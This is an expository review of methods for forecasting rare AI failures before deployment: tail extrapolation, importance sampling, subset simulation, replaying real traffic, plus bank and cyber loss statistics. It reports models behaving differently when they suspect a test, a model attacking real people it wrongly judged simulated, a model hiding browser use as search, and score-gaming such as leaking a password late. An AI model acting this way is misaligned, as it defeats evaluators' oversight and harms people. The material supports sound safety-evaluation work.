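A smaller experiment came closer to real use. The researchers sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term from the instructions. For deployments of up to 10,000 queries, the method's forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the highest p in the test would remain the highest in deployment gave an average error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3. When the highest p was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the method correctly forecast the rise above 50% in 75% of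 cases. The key term is a rough measure of harm, because a response can include it without being useful to an attacker.

Jones and colleagues also tested for misaligned actions. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. When no system prompt in the test had pushed that chance above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors rose to 14 points for their forecasts and 18 for the log-normal fit. A model's multiple-choice answers may differ from how it acts in open-ended work.

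### How far the results extend

In every experiment, the test and deployment queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model or users who find new applications for it. Their forecasts have no error bars, although they depend on ten scores that would differ in another test.

The deployments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests, and small enough that the researchers could have used them as tests. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the line across six factors of ten, twice as many as they checked, though they expect the method to reach billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts for unseen queries, but its deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of its test set, and paraphrases of the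 same request could appear in both.

A developer could shorten the extrapolation by continuing to forecast after release. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the line as real queries arrive and estimating how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. This would suit an approval that lapses after a fixed period, since the evidence for renewing it would come from actual use.

### Three sources of error

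Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse mathematically why these forecasts miss. They show that, for large test sets,

forecast score − highest deployment score = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

The remainder is negligible for exponential and lognormal tails but not for power laws or for scores with a ceiling.

The rank term is the error that would remain if the true tail were perfectly straight. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as a 1-in-1,000 score, but by luck it may really be a 1-in-300 or a 1-in-5,000 score. On average, the top scores are more extreme than the method assumes, so the fitted line usually climbs too fast. With ten scores and a deployment 100 times larger than the test, the average forecast would be right for a deployment 4.6 times larger than the real one. The overestimate grows as the forecast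 extends further beyond the test. This may explain why, in one experiment, Jones and colleagues' forecasts were slightly too high, and more so for longer forecasts. A different formula for placing the ten points removes the average bias, but individual forecasts would still be too high or too low by chance.

The curvature term arises when the true tail bends. The line's forecast is too high if scores rise more and more slowly as queries become rarer, and too low if they rise faster and faster. The bend depends on the model and on how the evaluator measures risk, so no single correction works for every case.

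The occupancy term comes from rare kinds of query that appear in the deployment but not in the test. If one query in 10,000 uses a new jailbreak, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million will contain about 100. The line then describes only the ordinary queries, and the forecast can be far too low. Such rare queries put a bump in the tail, which also invalidates the convex bound of Lam and Mottet. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecaster who sees only common inputs can predict a model's scores on rare ones if the two sets of scores are only weakly related. Better statistics would not reduce this error, although they would reduce the other two.

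### Forecasts on real toxic prompts

To test the method on prompts that people actually write, Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They defined p as the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. They ran it on eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, six from the Qwen3 family and five from Google's Gemma 3 family.

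For all eleven models, the median forecast from 44 prompts was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest below the true highest probability, the true value was between 5 and 55 times the forecast for nine models, and 160 and 246 times for the two largest Gemma models. Across both families, model size did not predict how far off the forecast would be.

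These figures make the method look worse than it usually is, because they take each model's worst deployment size and use fewer than half as many prompts as the smallest test by Jones and colleagues. But large errors also occurred with more data. In one example, Schwarzer and Niekum tested Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest Qwen3 model, on 250 prompts and fitted the line to the 50 highest scores. The deployment set had 2,050 prompts, only about eight times as many. The highest probability in that set was 3.2%, but the forecast was about 0.05%, which is 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. The model would have passed a gate that capped worst-query risk at 1%. Schwarzer and Niekum chose this example to illustrate a large error, and it was the ninth-largest underestimate among 40 sets of prompts.

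Adding a standard safety margin to every forecast would not reliably fix this, because the direction of the error varied. When Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to other measures on WildChat, such as reply length and a toxicity rating, the forecasts were too high on average, apparently because those measures approach a ceiling beyond the range of the test. Even for offensive words, the direction changed with the size of the test. When deployments were ten times larger than the test, the forecasts for Qwen3-0.6B were too low on average from tests of 1,000 prompts and slightly too high from tests of 5,000.

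### When deployment differs from the test

All of these errors occurred with test and deployment prompts from the same source. If the sources differ, the forecast has a further error, equal to the gap between the two distributions at the rarity being forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, for a large enough deployment, this gap can be arbitrarily large even when the two distributions are almost identical by common measures.

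The proof starts with test scores that have an exponential tail. The deployment distribution is the same, except that two queries in every N come from a group with much higher scores. As N grows, that group's share of queries approaches zero, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions does too. The Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, also approaches zero. Yet the 1-in-N score stays higher in deployment than in testing by whatever amount is chosen for the proof.

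For example, suppose N is a million and the gap is as large as the one between the worst of a million test queries and the worst of 22 billion. Under the formula, an evaluator would need more than 90,000 deployment queries, on average, to gather 20-to-1 evidence that the distributions differ at all. A developer who shows that test prompts closely resemble real traffic has therefore shown very little about the worst query in that traffic.

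An assumption about the tail itself is more useful. If the evaluator can argue that queries above any high score are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, they can allow for the difference by forecasting for ten times as many queries, though the method's other errors remain. In the earlier example, this raises the forecast for a million queries from 26% to 40%. The assumption may be reasonable for ordinary users whose habits drift, but an attacker who searches for high-scoring queries could make them far more than ten times as common.

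### Training a model to fail predictably

Because no forecasting method can avoid every error, Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. They fit the line to the test scores, measure how far the highest deployment scores are from it, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error. They draw a new split at every step because a model trained on a fixed split learned to fit only that split.

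A model can also become predictable by failing more often. In an early trial where a model had to protect a password, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment that would raise a prompt's risk score and penalises changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

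The main language experiment used the same password game with Qwen3-0.6B. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that a computer had optimised against the model, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, so the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.8 instead of 57. Ordinary safety training, which only lowers the probability of a leak, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6, as did a statistical correction to the original forecasts.

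In the second main experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a grid and avoid traps, which only a few layouts contained. Training the agent for predictability cut the squared error by a factor of 14, and training it simply to perform better cut the error by a factor of 15. Training for predictability was ahead only after both methods received a statistical correction, when it cut the error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for performance training.

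Predictability training can also make a risk score a worse measure of safety. Forecasts improved in all 12 of the first runs on the toxic WildChat prompts, and the highest probability of an offensive opening fell by 47 to 83 orders of magnitude, depending on model size. But when Schwarzer and Niekum checked some of the trained models on ordinary prompts, none gave a usable reply, and most replies consisted of asterisks. An evaluator who looked only at the risk score and its forecast would have approved these models. The penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour had been measuring the wrong part of the response.

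A gentler version of the training avoided the collapse. It reduced the squared error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts, and the models still answered normally. In the example where the forecast was off by 1.8 orders of magnitude, the error shrank to 0.3 orders, and the highest probability fell from 3.2% to 0.04%.

A subtler danger is that a model learns to misbehave in ways the score does not measure. The password score covers only the first word or word fragment of a reply, so a model could lower it by leaking the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a version of Qwen3 with four billion parameters. Before training, 388 replies leaked the password, 170 of them only after the opening. After training, no replies leaked it, though by the rule of three this would still allow a leak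 rate of up to about 0.04% if the replies were independent. They recommend checking trained models with measurements not used in training. This is easy for a password, because a computer can search for it, but much harder for a behaviour such as deception.

The training also needs deployment-sized sets of prompts that resemble those the model will later face. It could therefore help a developer who repeatedly forecasts risk on new batches of familiar prompts, but it offers little protection against kinds of attack missing from the training prompts. The largest model Schwarzer and Niekum trained had eight billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to frontier systems.

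### Likelihood without severity

These methods forecast the probability of a behaviour, but not the size of the resulting loss. In the experiment on dangerous substances, a 1% elicitation probability counts the same for an irritant gas as for a nerve agent, although the possible losses differ enormously. An elicitation probability cannot exceed 1, so its mean is always finite, whereas the mean of a heavy-tailed loss can be infinite. The heavy tail that matters for expected harm comes from what people do with the model's answer and how far the damage spreads.

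The forecasts are better suited to a limit on behaviour, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored had adopted such a limit. For a limit on expected harm, the forecasts can supply only the probability of failure, which is the first factor in Srivastava's formula, and running more queries through the model will not reveal the other two.

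## Experiments that sample rare failures directly

Forecasting from the highest test scores requires assuming that the tail keeps its shape beyond them. Evaluators can avoid that assumption by making rare failures common in the test and then correcting for their increased frequency. Importance sampling and subset simulation both work this way. Engineers and physicists used them long before language models existed.

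### Importance sampling

Suppose an evaluator wants the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one query. Instead of sampling from the model, they sample from a second distribution in which harmful answers are common. They then weight each answer x by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability that the real model would give it and q(x) is its probability under the second distribution. After k draws,

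estimate = (1/k) × the sum of h(x_i) × p(x_i)/q(x_i), for i from 1 to k

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. Language models suit this method because an evaluator with access to a model can calculate the exact probability of any answer by multiplying the probabilities of its words.

For example, suppose the real model gives one particular harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000, and the second distribution gives it half the time. Each harmful draw has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About 500 of 1,000 draws will be harmful, so the weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of about 0.0001. The standard error is about 3% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need ten million answers to be as precise.

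The estimate is correct on average if the second distribution can produce every harmful answer that the real model can, but a single estimate may still be badly wrong. Suppose the real model has two harmful answers, A with probability 9 × 10^-5 and B with 10^-5, but the second distribution produces A only once in 1,000 draws and B half the time. An evaluator who takes 1,000 draws has a 37% chance of never seeing A. If that happens, the estimate will be about 10^-5, a tenth of the true value, and the hundreds of consistent draws of B will make it look precise.

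### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton applied rare-event estimation to language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They estimated how often an input drawn from a given distribution would make a model produce one particular token (a word or word fragment). Harm usually depends on the whole answer, which Angell, Singhal and colleagues examine in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

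They gave five safety-trained open models 313 harmful queries without jailbreaks. They randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each query, and another model judged which were harmful. For comparison, they also had the models answer each query once by always choosing the most likely next token.

| Model | Queries with a harmful answer when asked once | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
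|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Harmful answers can be rare even when the figure in the last column is high, because a query with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 attempts. Similarly, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would make 63% of safe queries look unsafe. The low figure for Olmo suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, but any estimate of a small probability is reliable only if the judge's error rate is even smaller.

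Importance sampling matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate probabilities near 10^-4 from 500 answers, whereas 500 directly sampled answers would include no harmful ones 95% of the time. However, Angell and colleagues excluded queries that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 direct samples from this comparison. Their method also produced estimates of 10^-7 and lower, which nobody has checked. It requires the model's weights, so an outside evaluator could not use it on most frontier models.

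The estimates also varied greatly with the wording of a query, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate of harm in use. When the researchers had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each query, the probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million for the original and 19% for the worst rewording. Even if the other 24 rewordings were perfectly safe, a user who picked one of the 26 versions at random would have a 0.7% chance of a harmful answer, thousands of times the estimate for the original.

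### Sampling far into the tail

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use a method from statistical physics that needs only the model's outputs. They choose a score that measures the behaviour of interest and multiply the probability of each text by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. To sample from this altered distribution, they cut a text at a random point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the new version by a rule that favours high scores. They repeat this with several bias strengths and reweight the combined results to recover the original probabilities.

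The researchers tested a model with eight million parameters that writes children's stories, and estimated how often it produces text that is very hard to read. According to the paper's plain-language summary, eight million generated texts were enough to study outputs that should occur only once in a hundred trillion, a rate too low to confirm by direct sampling. When the researchers doubled the length of their runs, some estimates in the tail changed by nearly 100%, so they claim only that these estimates are likely to be of the right order of magnitude.

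An error of that size would not matter if the limit were 10^-6 and the estimate 10^-14. But the result applies to a single prompt, and each new prompt needs its own run. In a later comparison, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) used 128,000 generated texts for each estimate made with this method.

The method also needs a score that rises gradually as answers get closer to failure. Readability scores do, but a pass/fail measure doesn't show which harmless answers are closer to failure. Dorman and colleagues suggest replacing such a measure with a graded one, though the efficiency of the estimate then depends on how well the replacement is chosen.

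### Subset simulation

Subset simulation splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. The evaluator sets rising levels of severity, L1 to L4, and multiplies the chance of reaching L1 by the chance of reaching each further level from the one before:

P(severity ≥ L4) = P(≥ L1) × P(≥ L2, given ≥ L1) × P(≥ L3, given ≥ L2) × P(≥ L4, given ≥ L3)

If each of these four probabilities is 0.1, their product is 10^-4.

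An evaluator might run 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 with the most severe results. The lowest severity among those 100 becomes L1. The evaluator then makes small random changes to these prompts to produce 900 more, rejecting any change that takes the severity below L1, and keeps the 100 most severe of the resulting 1,000. Reaching a 1-in-10,000 event this way takes 3,700 runs and yields about 100 examples. Direct sampling would need a million runs to find as many.

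Errors at each level multiply, so overestimating all four probabilities by 20% roughly doubles the result. The new prompts are also close variants of the old ones, so if the worst failures have nothing in common with the moderately severe ones, the search may never reach them and the estimate will be too low. A system that behaves perfectly until an attacker finds one exploit would be a hard case for this method, as it was for the convex bounds described earlier.

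In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues apply subset simulation to ten open models and two frontier models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their method, RareTrap, works through an ordinary programming interface. It measures runaway length on all twelve models and repetition on the open ones. These behaviours waste computing power but are not dangerous in themselves.

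All twelve models received artificial prompts from the same random generator. Among the open models, the estimated chance of a reply of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. The estimate was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high setting.

Eshra and colleagues warn that these figures are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The figures depend on the generator, and changing it cut the estimate for another Nemotron model from 54.5% to 0.9%. The researchers compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four settings and found close agreement, but they make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

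Unlike a pass/fail test, subset simulation also estimates the probability of exceeding each intermediate severity level, which gives several points on an exceedance curve. But severity here means the length or repetitiveness of a reply, not the size of the resulting loss.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI tests models on real traffic, which avoids having to invent a distribution of prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method. The researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and a grading model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to real replies and compare the rates.

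The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. Across 60 pairs of behaviour and release, the correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates was 0.91.

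That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are over 100 times as common as others and most change little between releases. In the paper's figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates. Simply reusing the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, gives about 0.87. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this simple baseline, and their test did not support the prediction. (They had revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out, but before looking at the outcomes.)

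The simulation was more useful when behaviour changed. Among prohibited kinds of content whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7. This result is more relevant to release decisions, because a developer making one mostly wants to know what has become worse.

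The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was in how often it used a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, so the model would have wrongly passed a threshold of 10 per 100,000. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the live system, not from changes in what users asked. If the simulation had matched the live system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

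Such a match is harder for agents, whose actions depend on files and networks that keep changing. OpenAI tested a version in which another model simulates the results of the agent's actions. When the simulating model had access to the original code and records of past results, the simulated runs were so realistic that a model asked to pick out the real run was right only about half the time.

OpenAI says the method can measure rates down to about 1 in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, a behaviour at that rate would occur 5,000 times daily. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

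The lowest rate that an audit can rule out is higher for new kinds of misbehaviour, because an auditor must notice them before anyone can count them. When the researchers audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, they could rule out new kinds only at rates above about 1 in 35,000. That figure assumes the audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times.

Outside evaluators can run a less accurate version on public conversations. With 100,000 WildChat conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's private data.

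### When the model suspects a test

A test rate can be a poor guide to deployment even if the queries are typical, because the model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Let s be the share of cases in which it does. Then

failure rate = s × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose a model never fails on cases it classifies as tests and fails on 1% of the others. If it classifies 96% of test cases but only 5% of real cases as tests, its failure rate will be 0.04% in testing and 0.95% in deployment, about 24 times as high. Running more test cases of the same kind would only make the 0.04% estimate more precise.

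The figure of 96% is realistic. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model may have considered this without believing it, and the figure does not measure how often the suspicion changed its behavior.

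If the suspicion does change behaviour, most of the test cases are uninformative about deployment. In 1,000 cases without a failure, the model would have suspected nothing in only about 40. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate when it suspects nothing is then about 7%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 cases counted. An evaluator could give those 40 cases more weight, as in importance sampling, but they may be unusual in other ways. If the model suspected a test every time, reweighting would not help, because no case would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. A model can also suspect a test without writing this down, so the evaluator may not know which cases to reweight.

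Evaluators also cannot assume that a model always behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that attacks because it thinks its targets are simulated could fail more often in tests than in deployment. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so its belief in a simulation does not fully explain the failures.

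Correcting a test rate therefore requires measuring the size and direction of the effect. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic has published almost nothing on either for Mythos 5.2. The company reported that in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, the model's internal activity linked suspicion of a test to a substantive choice. This measure is stricter than AISI's, but it does not show whether the choices became safer or more dangerous.

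Models are less likely to recognise a test when it resembles real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled about 5% of both the real and the simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of cases from traditional evaluations. Newer models may be better at telling simulated conversations from real ones.

The same researchers suggest extending the simulation to rarer failures by sampling more of the conversations likely to go wrong and reweighting the results. This would combine importance sampling with real traffic, though they have not yet tried it. The method would miss failures that depend on abilities or tools the previous model lacked if nothing in the old conversations would prompt the new model to use them.

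## What records of bank and cyber losses show

Bank regulators once let estimates from records of real losses determine how much capital a bank had to hold. Under Basel II, the international banking standard of 2004, a bank could use its own model to set its capital against operational losses, which come from fraud, mistakes, failed systems and lawsuits, not from bad loans or falling markets. The capital had to cover a year's losses in all but one year in 1,000. Basel II required five years of the bank's own loss records, or three if the bank had just adopted the method. Banks supplemented these with losses at other banks and scenarios written by their own experts.

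### How banks estimated a 1-in-1,000-year loss

Banks typically used the loss distribution approach, which models the frequency and severity of losses separately, like the insurance model used by Carpenter and colleagues. Under this approach, a bank sorts its losses by business line and by type, such as external fraud. For each group, it fits one distribution to the number of losses per year and another to their sizes. It then simulates a very large number of years, drawing the number of losses in each year and the size of each loss from these distributions. The estimate for the group is the annual total that only one simulated year in 1,000 exceeds. The bank then combines the estimates for all the groups.

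When losses are heavy-tailed, most of the total in an extreme year usually comes from one loss. If there are m losses a year, the 1-in-1,000-year total is therefore close to the size that only one loss in 1,000 × m exceeds. Suppose a bank's business line has ten losses a year above $1 million, and their sizes follow a power law. To estimate the 1-in-1,000-year total, the bank needs to know the size that only one loss in 10,000 exceeds, but five years of records contain only 50 losses.

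| Tail exponent | 1-in-1,000-year loss |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | $2.2 billion |
| 1.0 | $10 billion |
| 0.7 | $520 billion |

If the Hill estimate from those 50 losses is exactly 1, the 95% range for the answer runs from about $780 million to $130 billion. Two banks with identical risks, both applying the same method honestly, would have about a one-in-five chance of reporting figures that differ by more than a factor of ten.

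Real bank data produced exponents in this range. Chen and Wang describe a 2004 analysis by Moscadelli of losses collected by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international banking standards. The exponents for the eight business lines ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six were below 1, which implies an infinite mean, but only two of those six were significantly below 1 at the 95% level, so the data did not rule out a finite mean for the other four.

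Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006), in *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, examined what such fits mean for risk management, including diversification. Normally, a bank with two independent business lines needs less than twice the capital of a bank with one, because both lines rarely have a terrible year together. For power-law losses with exponent a, the 1-in-1,000-year loss for two identical independent lines is about 2^(1/a) times the loss for one, or 1.6 times at an exponent of 1.5 and 2.7 times at 0.7. When the exponent is below 1, the mean is infinite and this factor exceeds 2, so the model assigns more capital to the combined bank than to two separate banks with one line each.

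A single loss can also make up much of the total. With an exponent of 0.7, the sum of a large number of losses averages only about 3.3 times the largest one, however many there are. Degen, Embrechts and Lambrigger (2007) discuss this as the case in which one claim causes ruin. They also note early warnings against too much optimism about applying tools from market risk, where daily price changes provide far more data.

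### Why regulators abandoned the method

The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (March 2016) proposed removing the option of using internal models. The Committee called such modelling "unduly complex" and said that it had produced excessive variability in risk-weighted assets, the total from which regulators calculate a bank's required capital. Some banks had ended up with too little capital. The Committee attributed part of the variability to the wide range of modelling practices, which made banks hard to compare and eroded confidence in their capital ratios.

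Some of the spread must have reflected real differences in risk, and some may have come from banks choosing models that gave low figures, since a lower figure reduced the capital they had to hold. Regulators were unlikely to be able to tell these causes apart by waiting for losses. If 100 banks with independent losses all report a correct 1-in-1,000-year figure, a regulator should expect about one case in ten years of a bank's annual losses exceeding its figure. If the chance of exceeding the figures were three times as high, the regulator would still see at most one such case about 20% of the time.

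The replacement does not ask banks to estimate a tail. The European Banking Federation's *EBF final response to the BCBS consultative* (2016) describes the proposal as a single method without internal models, which combines an indicator of the bank's volume of business with its own past losses. In the version that the Committee adopted in December 2017, the required capital is

capital = B × ln(e − 1 + (L/B)^0.8)

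where B depends on the bank's income and expenses, L is 15 times its average annual operational loss over ten years, and e is about 2.718. A bank for which L equals B must hold B. If its losses were ten times as high, it would have to hold only about 2.1 times B. One enormous loss therefore has a limited effect on the requirement, and national regulators may remove the effect of past losses altogether.

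This formula is easy to check and gives comparable results, but it doesn't show which bank is most exposed to a loss that hasn't happened yet. Like the capability thresholds in AI companies' frameworks, it replaces an estimate of harm with something an evaluator can measure.

Swiss insurance regulation offers a compromise by providing default exponents. Chen and Wang report that a standard document for the Swiss Solvency Test, which sets insurers' capital, gives defaults between 1 and 2 for most large damage losses and 1 for some aircraft insurance. These defaults prevent two insurers with the same business from getting very different results by chance. The results can still be wrong, but the main assumption is public, so critics can dispute it.

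The Basel episode is a reason for caution about any rule that lets AI developers use their own tail estimates to decide whether to release a system. Banks had data on actual dollar losses, and regulators with legal powers examined their models, but the estimates still varied too much for the Committee to rely on them.

### Cyber losses

Cyber losses resemble the harms that AI systems might cause more closely than bank losses do, because cyber losses and AI harms can both spread through shared software. The early evidence was based on counts of stolen records, not amounts of money. According to *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021), Maillart and Sornette found in 2010 that the number of personal identities lost per incident followed a power law with an exponent of 0.7, plus or minus 0.1. The result held for businesses, schools and universities, governments and medical institutions.

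The mean cost of a breach can be finite even if the mean number of stolen records is infinite. If cost grows as the number of records to the power b, the tail exponent for cost is the tail exponent for records divided by b. With an exponent of 0.7 for records, the mean cost is finite if b is below 0.7, which means that a breach with ten times as many records costs less than about five times as much. Some research finds that the loss per record declines as breaches get larger, which would put b below 1 but not necessarily below 0.7.

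*Time dynamics of cyber risk* (2023) estimates tail exponents for both the number of records breached and the money lost. Eling, Ibragimov and Ning used Advisen (a commercial database of cyber incidents), SAS OpRisk (publicly reported operational losses above $100,000) and breach records from the nonprofit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (PRC). They separated malicious incidents, such as hacking, from negligent ones, such as accidental disclosure. The table gives the estimates from their preferred regression method, under one procedure for choosing where the tail begins.

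| Data | Measure | Losses in the tail | Exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisen, malicious | Money | 87 | 0.90 | 0.63–1.17 |
| Advisen, negligent | Money | 34 | 0.64 | 0.33–0.94 |
| SAS cyber, malicious | Money | 67 | 0.97 | 0.64–1.29 |
| SAS cyber, negligent | Money | 43 | 1.15 | 0.66–1.64 |
| SAS non-cyber, malicious | Money | 127 | 1.05 | 0.79–1.30 |
| SAS non-cyber, negligent | Money | 353 | 1.11 | 0.95–1.28 |
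| PRC, malicious | Records | 572 | 0.43 | 0.38–0.48 |
| PRC, negligent | Records | 1,218 | 0.50 | 0.46–0.54 |

Eling and colleagues conclude that cyber losses have an infinite mean in most cases. Their evidence is strong for losses measured in records but weaker for losses measured in money, where three of the four intervals for the tail index include values above 1. The estimates also depend on the method. For malicious losses in SAS, the Hill estimator with a lower starting point gives a tail index of 0.70 instead of 0.97, and its interval lies entirely below 1. Measured from the same starting loss, the 1-in-1,000 loss is about 16 times larger at 0.70 than at 0.97. Eling and colleagues prefer the regression because the Hill estimates were too low in their simulations.

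Other studies also find very heavy tails. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined losses from 2008 to 2020 and found that most had an infinite mean regardless of business sector or type of risk. It used the Hill estimator, so its exponents may also be too low.

The non-cyber rows of the table are also relevant to AI, because ordinary operational losses in SAS have exponents close to those for cyber losses in the same database. This suggests that a heavy tail may come less from anything specific to computers than from differences in size among the organisations that suffer the losses, some of which are thousands of times larger than others.

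### What the databases leave out

Of the 53,317 malicious incidents in Advisen, only 2,476 (4.6%) have a known financial loss. If larger losses are more likely to become public, the sample will overstate the size of losses. The estimated tail exponent will also be too low if this effect continues far into the tail. For example, if the chance of disclosure rises in proportion to the loss to the power 0.2, a true exponent of 1.1 will look like 0.9, and a finite mean will look infinite.

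Eling and colleagues tested for this kind of bias by comparing incidents shortly before and after US states began to require companies to disclose data breaches. If companies had been reporting mainly their largest incidents, the typical recorded incident should have become smaller once disclosure became mandatory. Most of the comparisons showed no significant change. But the test covers only breaches of personal data, and companies still don't have to disclose many other kinds of loss.

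Delay is a larger problem for anyone who needs a current estimate. Incidents in Advisen went unnoticed for an average of 182 days, then took another 836 days to enter the database. The number of recorded incidents therefore appears to fall in recent years even when the true number is rising. After correcting for the delay, Eling and colleagues found that the number of malicious incidents had grown exponentially for two decades, with no significant change in severity. An AI developer may release several newer models before a typical incident involving an older one would appear in such a database.

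### Events with many victims

A large accumulated loss, in which one cause harms many organisations, may behave differently from a large loss at a single company. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, studied such events using cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. Only four known events in that period caused economic losses of around $1 billion or more, too few to fit a curve, so the researchers added smaller events of the same kind. They used a language model to classify, from each claim's description, whether the loss shared a cause with others. This produced more than 150 events linked to over 5,000 claims. The researchers checked 300 of those claims by hand and found four errors.

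They measured an event by the number of organisations that filed claims, giving more weight to claims from years with fewer claims in the data. They could not use dollars directly, because insurance pays nothing below a deductible or above a limit, and many claims were still open. The four known catastrophes all ranked in the top ten by this measure. The ranking matched economic loss only approximately, since the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 had the highest estimated loss of the four, at $1.7 billion, but ranked third.

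The fitted power law has a density exponent of 1.74 and so a tail exponent of 0.74, which makes an event ten times as large about 5.5 times rarer. It passed Clauset and colleagues' goodness-of-fit test. A lognormal and a power law with an exponential cutoff both fitted slightly better, but not significantly. Henderson and colleagues used the pure power law for their forecasts because they wanted a worst case.

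They refitted the curve to 10,000 random resamples of the events and calculated return periods from each fit. The largest event in their data was the 2023 attack on users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program. An event that large had an average return period of 4.2 years. The average was 28 years for an event ten times as large, and 206 years for one 100 times as large, with a standard deviation of 621 years.

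The average return period of 206 years makes the risk look smaller than the fits imply. If two equally plausible fits gave return periods of 20 and 400 years, the average return period would be 210 years. But the annual probabilities would be 5% and 0.25%, which average about 2.6%, or one event in 38 years. An evaluator who wants the chance of an event next year should average the probabilities, because a few fits with very long return periods can raise the average return period without making the event much less likely.

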